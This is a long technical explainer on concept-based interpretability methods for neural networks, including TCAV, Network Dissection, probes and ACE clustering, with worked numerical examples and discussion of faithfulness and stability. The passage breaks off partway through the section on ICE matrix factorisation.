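# How concept-based explainers extract human-readable concepts from neural networks

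## What a concept-based explainer does

A concept-based explainer describes what a trained neural network has computed in words that people already use, such as "striped" or "wheel", instead of in pixels or single neurons. Research on these methods grew rapidly in the late 2010s, mostly with image classifiers, and has since spread to language models. Researchers developed them because they were dissatisfied with the usual way of explaining a prediction, which is to mark the parts of the input that mattered most.

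*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) uses a picture of a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive" to illustrate the ambiguity of saliency maps. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the output and highlights the pixels with the highest scores. If those pixels cover the car, the map can't show whether the classifier responded to "car", "red" or "sporty", since all three are in the same pixels. Readers therefore can't predict from the map how the classifier would label a red fire engine or a silver sports car, and such predictions are a large part of what people want an explanation for. A concept-based explanation aims to resolve the ambiguity by giving "car", "red" and "sporty" separate scores.

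Saliency maps have other limits. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that each map covers only one picture. The ears may be highlighted more strongly in one cat photograph than in another, so a person has to inspect many maps by eye to judge how much ears matter to the class "cat", and has no way to ask about ears specifically. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) note more generally in their survey, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that locating the important region of an input may not explain what the network recognised there.

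### Activations, directions and concepts

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is called its activation. If the list has 512 entries, the activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is also a list of 512 numbers. Multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding the results measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

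Some concepts have a neuron of their own. But Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that neurons in language models tend to respond to many concepts at once, and in image networks a concept often spreads over several units. Most methods therefore represent a concept by a direction, which can draw on every neuron in the layer. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, also describe methods that use clusters of nearby activations, or regions with curved boundaries. A curved boundary can follow a concept more closely, but the resulting link between concept and activation is itself hard to interpret.

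Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, supply notation wide enough for nearly all of this. Cut the model *f* at one layer. The lower part, *h*, maps an input to its activation, and the upper part, *g*, maps the activation to the output:

*f* = *g* ∘ *h*, that is, *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)).

A concept is a function *c* from inputs to the interval [0,1], where 0 means the property is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between represent degrees. A concept extractor is a function *e* from activations to [0,1]. When a user has a concept *c* in mind, the aim is to find an extractor such that *e*(*h*(*x*)) is close to *c*(*x*).

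A concept is defined without reference to any network. "Red", for example, is a property of photographs whether or not anyone has trained a classifier on them. An extractor, however, is specific to one layer of one model, and the choice of layer matters. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that earlier layers are better for comparing textures and colours, and later layers are better for comparing objects.

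In an invented example, a layer with only three numbers produces (2, 1, 0) for the red sports car and (0, 1, 2) for a blue one. The direction for "red" is (1, 0.5, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2.5 for the red car and −1.5 for the blue one. The extractor subtracts a threshold of 1 and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The red car gets a value of 0.82 for "red" and the blue car gets 0.08.

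That shows only that the layer carries information about redness. An explanation also has to connect the value to the output. Suppose the extractors for "car" and "sporty" give 0.98 and 0.90, and the score for "positive" is a weighted sum of the three values, with weights of 0.1 for "car", 2.0 for "red" and 0.3 for "sporty". The contributions are about 0.10, 1.64 and 0.27. Red contributes the most, so the fire engine should score high and the silver sports car low. Marconato and colleagues describe explanations of this form, which list each concept's value with its weight. The sum is exact here because the example makes the output a linear function of the concepts. In an ordinary trained network, the upper part *g* may contain many more layers, and a method has to estimate each contribution, for instance by setting one concept to zero and measuring how much the output changes.

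Many things can count as a concept. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) include everything from "sports" to "dropout regularization in recurrent networks", as well as matters of style such as sarcasm. They count something as a concept if a person with the right background could recognise it in a piece of text. Explanations also take different forms. Poeta and colleagues distinguish explanations that relate a concept to an output class, attach a concept to a particular unit of the network, or show the parts of an input where a concept appears. An explanation can cover a single prediction (local) or a whole class or model (global).

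### How the methods differ

Concept-based explainers differ in where their concepts come from. Before anyone examines the network, a person can name the concepts by collecting labelled examples or writing descriptions, or a language model can list them. Alternatively, a method can discover candidate concepts in the activations without concept labels, and someone names them afterwards. A discovered concept may already be familiar. Peng and colleagues give the example of a researcher who knows what "surprise" is but did not know that it predicted how many clicks a headline would get.

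The other difference is when the concepts enter. An explainer in the strict sense works post hoc: it takes a model that someone has already trained and leaves it as it is. The alternative is to build the model around concepts from the start, so that its output depends on them by design. Crossing the two differences gives four groups:

| | Concepts named in advance | Concepts discovered |
|---|---|---|
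| **Explainer applied after training** | Concept activation vectors, which are directions learned from labelled examples | Clustering, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring patterns in activations |
| **Model built around concepts** | Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and the output from them | Prototype networks, which compare an input with typical examples learned in training |

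Based on these differences, Poeta and colleagues suggest that someone choosing a method ask whether they can modify the model and whether they have data with concept labels. If the model already exists and must stay unchanged, only a post-hoc method will work. Such a method doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concepts in the explanation. A model built around concepts does have to represent them, and a person can change a concept's value and see how the output responds. However, someone has to train that model, and the simpler designs can lose accuracy.

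The distinction is less sharp than it appears in the table because, as Poeta and colleagues observe, models built around concepts are also deep neural networks. A reader can follow the step from "hooked beak" to "parrot", but the many layers that turn pixels into "hooked beak" may be as opaque as those in any other network.

*Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, sets out a common procedure for post-hoc concept discovery. The user splits the model at a layer, collects the activations there, and fits a second, smaller model that re-expresses them in terms of candidate concepts. The user then names the candidates and estimates how much each one contributes to the original model's predictions. Because the naming comes after the fitting, a name can be wrong even when the second model fits the activations well.

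### Two ways for an explanation to fail

A concept-based explanation describes a model in terms that particular people use. The description can be inaccurate even when those people understand the terms, or accurate but worded in terms they misunderstand.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a classifier might recognise sports cars by their low rooflines, even though most of the sports cars in its training photographs were red and its activations carry information about colour. An explainer could find a direction for "red" in those activations, find that it correlates with the output "sports car", and report that the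 model relies on redness. The report would be easy to understand but false, because repainting a car blue would not change the output. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains that such errors can arise because a classifier trained on activations to detect a concept is separate from the model, and may pick up a correlation that the model never uses.

Concept alignment is the degree to which a model's concept and a user's concept of the same name have the same meaning. (It is unrelated to the alignment of an AI system's goals.) Suppose an explainer labels a direction "sporty". The classifier does use this direction, and the explainer correctly predicts how much the output will change when the value along it changes. But the user takes "sporty" to mean low and fast, while the direction responds to racing stripes and spoilers, so a delivery van with stripes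 down its side gets a value near 1. The user therefore forms a false belief about how the classifier will treat vans, even though the explainer's numbers are correct.

A model can predict well even when its concepts are mislabelled. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats the relation between a model's concepts and a person's as a translation. It shows that a translation can be sound, in the sense that reasoning in either vocabulary leads to matching results, even if the words have opposite meanings. For example, if the variables labelled "red" and "blue" were swapped and every later rule were adjusted to match, the model's outputs would stay the same. Only comparing the variables with actual red and blue things would reveal the swap.

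Madsen and colleagues make much the same distinction in different terms. Their "causal faithfulness" concerns whether an attribution correctly describes a variable's role in producing the output. Their "semantic faithfulness" requires, among other things, that the human description of the variable be accurate and complete. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Changing the variable has exactly the effect that the attribution predicts, but the label omits the gender information that changes with it.

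Both properties are hard to measure. Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process to check whether an explanation is faithful to it. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) defines a faithfulness measure by two choices, a stand-in that computes an output from the explanation and a way of scoring the distance between that output and the model's own. Changing either may change the result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem for explanations of language models generally, noting that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next. Concept alignment is also hard to measure because it depends on the user. Marconato and colleagues observe that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and gibberish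 in one for the patient.

### Three approaches

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to let users ask questions about a model in terms of their own concepts by collecting examples of each concept, with little or no expertise in machine learning and without retraining anything. TCAV measures how sensitive an output such as "zebra" is to a concept such as "striped".

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that people may not think of the right concept to ask about, so they look for concepts by grouping the network's own activations. For basketball photographs, the most important concept they found was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. More recently, Peng and colleagues argue for using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts, though they acknowledge that simpler methods have often been better at detecting or steering a concept the researcher already has in mind.

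Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that post-hoc methods can fail when a network has never learned the concepts in question. They instead train the network to predict the user's concepts and compute its output from those predictions. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs have applied this idea to language models with Steerling-8B. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model on text labelled with concepts from a library of more than 33,000.

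Much of the disagreement is about which assumptions each side will accept without proof. Methods that start from the user's concepts require a standard for deciding when a direction in a network matches what the user meant. Training on concept labels still requires such a standard, since a model can predict the labels well and also encode other information in the same variables. Methods that discover concepts raise the questions of how closely those concepts match categories people would recognise, and whether a second run on the same model would produce the same ones. Every post-hoc method has to show that the model uses a concept and does not merely encode it. Madsen and colleagues focus their strongest criticism on this requirement because, in their view, nothing in ordinary training favours organising a network into units that an explainer could recover. Whichever approach supplies the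 concepts, researchers still need to test whether people who read the explanations understand the model any better.

Few researchers treat the approaches as mutually exclusive. Ghorbani and colleagues score their discovered concepts with TCAV. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, names them by comparing them with a large vocabulary, and then trains a concept bottleneck model on them. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) starts instead with a model trained on named concepts, looks for finer sub-concepts inside it, and names each one after its best match in a bank of human concepts that were not used in training. Every sub-concept therefore gets a name, even if its best match is poor, and several can get the same name.

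## Starting from the user's concepts

A method based on user-defined concepts starts with a question the user already has about the model. For example, a doctor using a model that grades eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, may want to know whether the grade depends on recognised signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms) or scars from laser treatment. The doctor supplies pictures that show the sign, or outlines it within pictures, and the method searches the network for something that responds to it.

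The answer is then in the doctor's own words, so nobody has to interpret a direction afterwards. Others can also check it. If a method identifies a unit as a water detector, anyone with new labelled pictures of water can count how often that holds. The drawback is that the user has to collect the labels and may never ask about the concept that mattered.

### Matching units to labelled regions

Researchers had looked through the pictures that most activated individual units and found units that seemed to detect lamps or bicycle wheels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the comparison between units and concepts for convolutional networks. A unit in such a network applies the same small pattern detector all over a picture, which gives an activation map, a grid with one number for each location. To compare these maps with concepts, they merged five collections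 of labelled images into a dataset called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and for most of them the labels mark the exact pixels. A pixel can have several labels, such as "black", "leg" and "cat" for a pixel on a black cat's leg.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
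3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, compare the active pixels with the labelled pixels over the whole dataset.
5. Give the unit the name of the concept that matches best, provided the match is good enough.

The measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that are both active and labelled divided by the number that are either:

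IoU = |active ∩ labelled| / |active ∪ labelled|.

Suppose a unit is active on 60 pixels, the label "water" covers 80, and 40 pixels are in both. The union contains 60 + 80 − 40 = 100 pixels, so the IoU is 0.4. A unit active everywhere would cover all the water but score low, because the union would include every pixel in the dataset.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because six shared pixels would be enough in the example. But the maximum possible IoU can also be low. If sky fills 5% of all pixels and a unit is active on 0.5% of them, its IoU for "sky" can't exceed 0.1 even if every active pixel shows sky. A low IoU may therefore mean that the match is poor or only that the concept is common. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold affects how many detectors they count in each network but not how the networks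 rank.

Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers whether the labels described the image regions that activated each unit most. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, workers accepted 71% of the labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the gap to Broden, whose colour and texture labels fit only a minority of the patterns in that layer.

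Training aligned concepts with individual units in AlexNet more closely than chance can explain. Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of units is as easy to interpret as a single unit. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer could undo it, so the network could classify exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

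Alignment with a unit doesn't mean that the unit captures the whole concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, point out that a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts to represent, so at least some concepts must be spread over several. They also argue that looking only at the strongest activations favours the cases that are easiest to interpret. Their method learns a weight *w* for every unit in the layer and predicts that a pixel shows the concept if

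σ(*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ) > ½,

where *m* is 1 if the unit is above its threshold at that pixel and 0 otherwise, and σ is the logistic function. Using a single unit amounts to setting all the weights but one to zero, so the two approaches can be compared on the same labelled pictures.

Combinations of units did better on average than the best single unit in every category, and scored up to four times as high for some colours. For marking a concept's pixels, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For deciding whether a picture contained the concept, most categories stopped improving at around 50 units. Many units also contributed to several concepts. The rotation test found that a single unit matches a concept better than a random mixture does, and these results are compatible with it because the weights in these combinations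 were learned.

### Describing a unit with a formula

A unit may also respond to something that the dataset has no single word for. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still describe one unit at a time, but they join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit in their network responds to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they use a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each in every possible way, keeps the ten best results and repeats.

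In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was guaranteed because the longer formulas include the shorter ones as special cases. The formulas for individual units are more informative. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula lists pitches, courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and reaches an IoU of 0.17, so the one-word label is badly misleading about what the unit responds to.

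Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. They also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The formulas revealed crude rules in this model, such as a unit that favoured "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a formula described a unit, the less accurate the model was when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene classifier, the correlation was +0.31. A unit that matches a simple description well may therefore be evidence of a shortcut.

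Both methods consider only a unit's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each, since a unit may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another.

Beam search can also miss the best formula by discarding its beginning at an early step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search that always finds it. For pixels with one label, they calculate exactly how adding a concept changes the overlap, and for pixels with several labels, they calculate upper and lower limits. The search can then skip any formula whose upper limit is below the best score found so far. In cases where concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the explanations found by beam search did not have the best possible score.

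All of this depends on pictures in which people have outlined every concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes that requirement. The user types a list of concepts, and a segmentation model (a separate network that can outline whatever a text names) marks them in the pictures. The search for formulas then proceeds as before. On a scene classifier for which human labels were available, the machine-made outlines gave similar scores, with a mean IoU of 0.079 for the strongest activations, against 0.070 with human labels.

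The advantage was clearer for a classifier of bird species. The older method, using an existing set of labelled scenes, matched some of the classifier's units to objects such as "pool table" (IoU 0.328), although no pool table appears in the bird photographs. The new method could use a list of species, colours and body parts. A hundred people rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and for relevance to the task the new method averaged 4.30 and the older one 1.51. A third version, whose segmentation model was limited to a fixed set of words, averaged 2.59 for relevance but scored higher than the new method on how well the concepts fitted the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32). It often gave the label "bird", which is rarely wrong but explains little about how a model tells one species from another.

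However, the link between the user's word and the explanation now depends on a second neural network. For the strongest activations in the scene classifier, the human and machine outlines led to the same concepts only 56% of the time. Some disagreements were differences in wording, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others were errors by the segmentation model, which labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

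### Probes

The methods so far use a concept's location in a picture. Often the user knows only whether an input has the concept, and many concepts, such as sarcasm in a sentence, cannot be outlined. A probe needs only a yes-or-no label for each input. The user collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activations they produce at one layer, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's accuracy on inputs held back from training indicates how readily the concept can be read from that layer.

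Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016 as a way to compare the layers of a network. A linear probe learns a direction and a threshold, like those for "red" in the sports-car example. It is deliberately simple because a powerful classifier might compute the concept from raw information in the activation, and its success would reveal little about how the network had organised that information. Kim and colleagues used probes to compare layers and found that probes for colours were accurate throughout an image classifier, while probes for objects became more accurate in later layers.

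The best-known case study is of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues tested whether its network had learned to represent human players' concepts anyway. Chess suits this approach because a program can compute the labels. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that scored factors such as material and king safety separately when evaluating a position. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes for each concept at successive layers of AlphaZero's network and stages of its training, so they could plot where and when each concept became readable.

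Many human concepts became readable as training went on. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning from a handful of the concepts. Material was the best predictor early in training, and king safety and piece mobility gained weight later, which resembles the order in which people learn the game. These changes over time are important evidence of what the network learned, because a concept that a probe could read equally well before training would just be a property of the board. Even so, the probes establish only that the information is present, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

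A linear probe can also miss a concept that is present. Suppose the activations of striped animals form one cluster, those of striped fabrics form another, and those of pictures without stripes lie between them. No flat boundary can put both clusters on one side and everything else on the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022 for such cases. Their classifier, a support vector machine with a kernel, classifies a new activation by its similarity to the examples, so it can draw a curved boundary around each cluster. But Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that its computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples, while that of linear methods grows in proportion to the number. A region also has no single direction that stands for "more striped", and the most widely used test of whether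 a concept affects the output requires one.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

That test is TCAV, by Kim and colleagues. It starts with a linear probe, then measures how the output responds to the concept. For example, it can test whether stripes matter to a classifier's score for "zebra".

The user gathers pictures of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data, and a set of random pictures. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine were enough. The network processes both sets up to a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations with a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector (CAV), written *v*, is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped examples and scaled to length 1.

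Now take a photograph *x* of a zebra. As before, *h*(*x*) is its activation at the chosen layer, and *g* is the rest of the network, here the part that computes the score for "zebra". TCAV asks how fast that score changes if the activation moves a tiny distance ε in the direction of the CAV:

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [*g*(*h*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *g*(*h*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*g*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*.

This is the directional derivative. The gradient ∇*g* lists how sensitive the score is to each entry of the activation, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding as before. Suppose a layer has three numbers, the gradient is (0.3, 0.6, 0.15) and the CAV is (⅔, ⅓, −⅔). The products are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, so the derivative is +0.3. Moving the activation by 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.003.

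A saliency map rests on the same kind of derivative, taken with respect to a pixel. Replacing the pixel with a concept gives one number per photograph that means the same thing for every photograph, so the numbers can be pooled. The TCAV score is the share of photographs in the class with a positive derivative:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

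A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" almost always raises the zebra score, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They use a *t*-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. If not, they discard the concept for that layer. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

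Many results matched common sense. For example, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Other results revealed unintended associations. "Female", for instance, strongly influenced the class "apron", although no one had trained the classifiers to recognise gender. These results don't prove that the scores are faithful.

Kim and colleagues therefore designed a test in which they could measure what a network relied on. They printed captions on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras and trained four networks, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it had depended on the captions. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the image. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people who saw saliency maps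 for some of the same networks identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. But nobody gave them the TCAV scores to interpret, so the experiment compares the scores themselves with people's interpretations of saliency maps.

For the eye scans, TCAV gave high scores to the relevant signs at the most severe grade. At the mild grade, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. This disagreement between model and expert pointed to a probable cause of a known error, which was that the model often graded mild cases too severely. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

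### How stable the score is

Suppose the class contains five photographs, with derivatives +0.3, +0.1, −0.2, +0.4 and +0.01. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. If a slightly different CAV changes only the last derivative, to −0.01, the average derivative falls slightly, from 0.122 to 0.118, but the score falls to 0.6. Because the score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, a change too small to matter for the model can greatly alter the explanation.

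Such changes happen in practice because the CAV depends on which random pictures the user samples. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that one run may give 0.7 and the next 0.5, which would lead to opposite conclusions about whether a concept has any effect. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variances of the CAV and the derivatives shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Experiments with images, tables and text, and with models that combine images and text, agreed with the theory.

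In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as *N* grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose true derivative is at or close to zero. If it is exactly zero, even a more precise CAV puts it above zero about half the time. Testing more photographs doesn't average out the problem, because they all share one CAV, and a small error in it can flip the sign of the derivative for many borderline inputs together.

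To remedy this, they suggest dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues had already recommended. With *s* independent runs, the variance falls in proportion to 1/*s*. They recommend a single large sample only when the user needs the direction itself, such as to steer a model. In that case, they suggest subtracting the average activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples. This requires no training, and earlier work had found it about 46 times faster on average.

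Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to split the sample. Each run then has fewer examples and a noisier CAV, which pushes the average towards 0.5 and makes a real effect look weaker. They argue that the fault lies in counting signs, and replace the count with a smooth function. For each input, they divide the derivative by τ, an estimate of how much it would vary from one CAV to another, and apply Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Φ turns large negative values into nearly 0, large positive values into nearly 1, and 0 into ½. The new score is the average over the class:

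score = average of Φ(κ · *S*(*x*)/τ(*x*)),

where κ sets how sharply the function rises. As κ grows, the score approaches ordinary TCAV.

In the example, let τ be 0.1 for all five photographs and κ be 1. The photographs then contribute 0.999, 0.841, 0.023, 1.000 and 0.540, and the score is 0.68. When the last derivative moves from +0.01 to −0.01, its contribution drops to 0.460 and the score drops to 0.66, a fall of less than 0.02 instead of the earlier 0.2.

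With κ = 1, each contribution can be read as the probability that the true derivative is positive given the estimate, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about the sign. A smaller κ reproduces the expected result of averaging several runs, with no more variance than averaging, and requires only one CAV. In an experiment with bird photographs, this version closely followed the averaged scores and varied less than they did. Ordinary TCAV varied the most. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the new score may add little for someone who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

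The smooth score discounts derivatives for being uncertain, not for being small. With enough examples, τ shrinks and a tiny but reliably positive derivative again counts as nearly 1. Smoothing also can't correct a CAV that points the wrong way. Some attributes in the bird data are more common in certain species, so a CAV learned from all the photographs together may partly represent species. When Schnoor and colleagues gave each species equal weight, some scores changed considerably.

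Someone may also change the score on purpose. Brown and Kvinge showed in 2021 that small changes to the example pictures can mislead TCAV without any change to the classifier. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used this attack to alter pictures of dots so that their activations resembled those of striped pictures. At the targeted layer of GoogLeNet, the score of "dotted" for the class "zebra" rose from 0.52 to 0.96. A user who downloads a ready-made set of concept examples is therefore trusting whoever prepared it.

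He and colleagues were mainly concerned with another problem, that the score depends on the layer. Across the layers of GoogLeNet, the score of "dotted" for zebras averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.22, and in one layer every concept they tested had a high score, so someone who picks a single layer could report almost any result. Their method, GCAV, computes a CAV at each layer, compresses the CAVs to a common size, trains a network to bring the versions of the same concept together, and fuses them into one vector. It then translates this vector back into each layer and computes TCAV scores as usual. With GCAV, the standard deviation for "dotted" fell to 0.02, and the attack raised its score only from 0.38 to 0.49 at the targeted layer.

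GCAV's greater consistency is unsurprising, because its training directly penalises differences between the layers' scores. Some of those differences may be real. Kim and colleagues found that textures such as stripes influenced the output from earlier layers and that other concepts had more influence near the end of the network, as one would expect if the network builds objects out of simpler patterns. A method that makes the layers agree could hide such differences. GCAV also protected only partially against the attack, which still raised its score, averaged over all layers, from 0.37 to 0.53. He and colleagues tested this protection on one concept in one class.

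### What the user has to get right

Every method here relies on labels that represent the concept and little else. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example photographs showed people in suits and the CAV therefore represented clothing as well as the job. Wenkmann and Garreau cite other work in which a CAV changed with the concept's position in the picture, overlapped with CAVs for related concepts, or pointed in a quite different direction when the examples came from another dataset.

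Good labels can be hardest to find where they would be most useful. Some methods for repairing a biased classifier use a CAV to represent the misleading feature, such as a watermark that appears mostly on one class, and then suppress the CAV's direction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that developers rarely have the labels these methods need, which show which pictures contain the feature. They tried to obtain the labels automatically by grouping the classifier's saliency maps. This worked poorly when the feature was complex or when very few pictures broke the link between feature and class, as happens when the bias is strong.

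Most of the methods also assume that a concept has a simple shape in activation space, either a threshold on one unit or a flat boundary through the whole layer. If a linear probe fails, the network may lack the concept or may represent it in a way the probe can't capture, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. A probe with a curved boundary can help distinguish them, but its success may be partly due to the more powerful classifier rather than to what the network represents.

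The list of concepts also has to be complete enough. TCAV can show that stripes matter more than dots, but not that an untested third pattern matters more than either. Methods that search a large vocabulary return the nearest available word. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it detects something Broden doesn't label, even if the concept is clear to a person. La Rosa and Gilpin's method described one unit with "trade name" and similar terms, and the match improved after they looked at the pictures and added shops to the list. Mu and Andreas's search described another unit as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person had to look at the pictures to notice that they all showed vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.

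## Discovering concepts by clustering and matrix factorisation

Ghorbani and colleagues prefer to search the activations for concepts because a user could test an unlimited number of them and people bring their own biases to the choice. Their best example is the basketball classifier that relied on jerseys. Of the 50 basketball photographs they checked from its training data, 48 contained a jersey. The shortcut makes sense in hindsight, but someone listing concepts to test for "basketball" would probably start with the ball, the hoop and the court.

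### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani and colleagues call their method ACE, for Automated Concept-based Explanation. They wanted the examples of a concept to be meaningful on their own, to resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and to matter to the prediction. ACE explains one class at a time, such as "police van":

1. Take 50 photographs of the class and cut up each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to contain objects, and the small ones contain parts, textures and colours.
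2. Resize each segment to fit the classifier's input, fill the space around it with grey, and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Sort the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and discard clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
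5. Rank the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores.

The third step assumes that segments with similar activations also look similar to people. The fourth removes accidental clusters, such as many nearly identical segments from a patch of grass in a single photograph. Asphalt survives this step because it appears in almost every picture of a police van, so the ranking has to show whether it matters. For the classifier Ghorbani and colleagues examined, the word "Police" on the van was important and the asphalt was not.

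Thirty people evaluated ACE's concepts in two tests. In the first, participants saw six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. In the second, they chose the more meaningful of two sets of segments, one from a single concept and one drawn at random from the same class. They chose the single-concept set 95.6% of the time, but when they described it in one word, only 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. For one set of pictures, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The difference matters because a classifier that looks for faces will behave differently from one that looks for people when someone turns away from the camera.

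To check the ranking, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the segments belonging to the five most important concepts. The classifier then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted examples of a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes they tested, the classifier still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For example, it classified a few patches of zebra skin as "zebra" even though nothing in the image was shaped like an animal.

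ACE provides no measure of what it leaves out. It discards many segments and assigns each remaining one to a single cluster, even if the segment shows two things. The procedure cannot be reversed to check how well the clusters account for the classifier's prediction.

### Factorising activations

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, made the procedure reversible. Their method, ICE, uses the activations at every location in a picture instead of cutting the picture into segments. It stacks them into a matrix *V*, with one row for each location and one column for each unit, and approximates this matrix by a product:

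*V* = *SP* + *U*.

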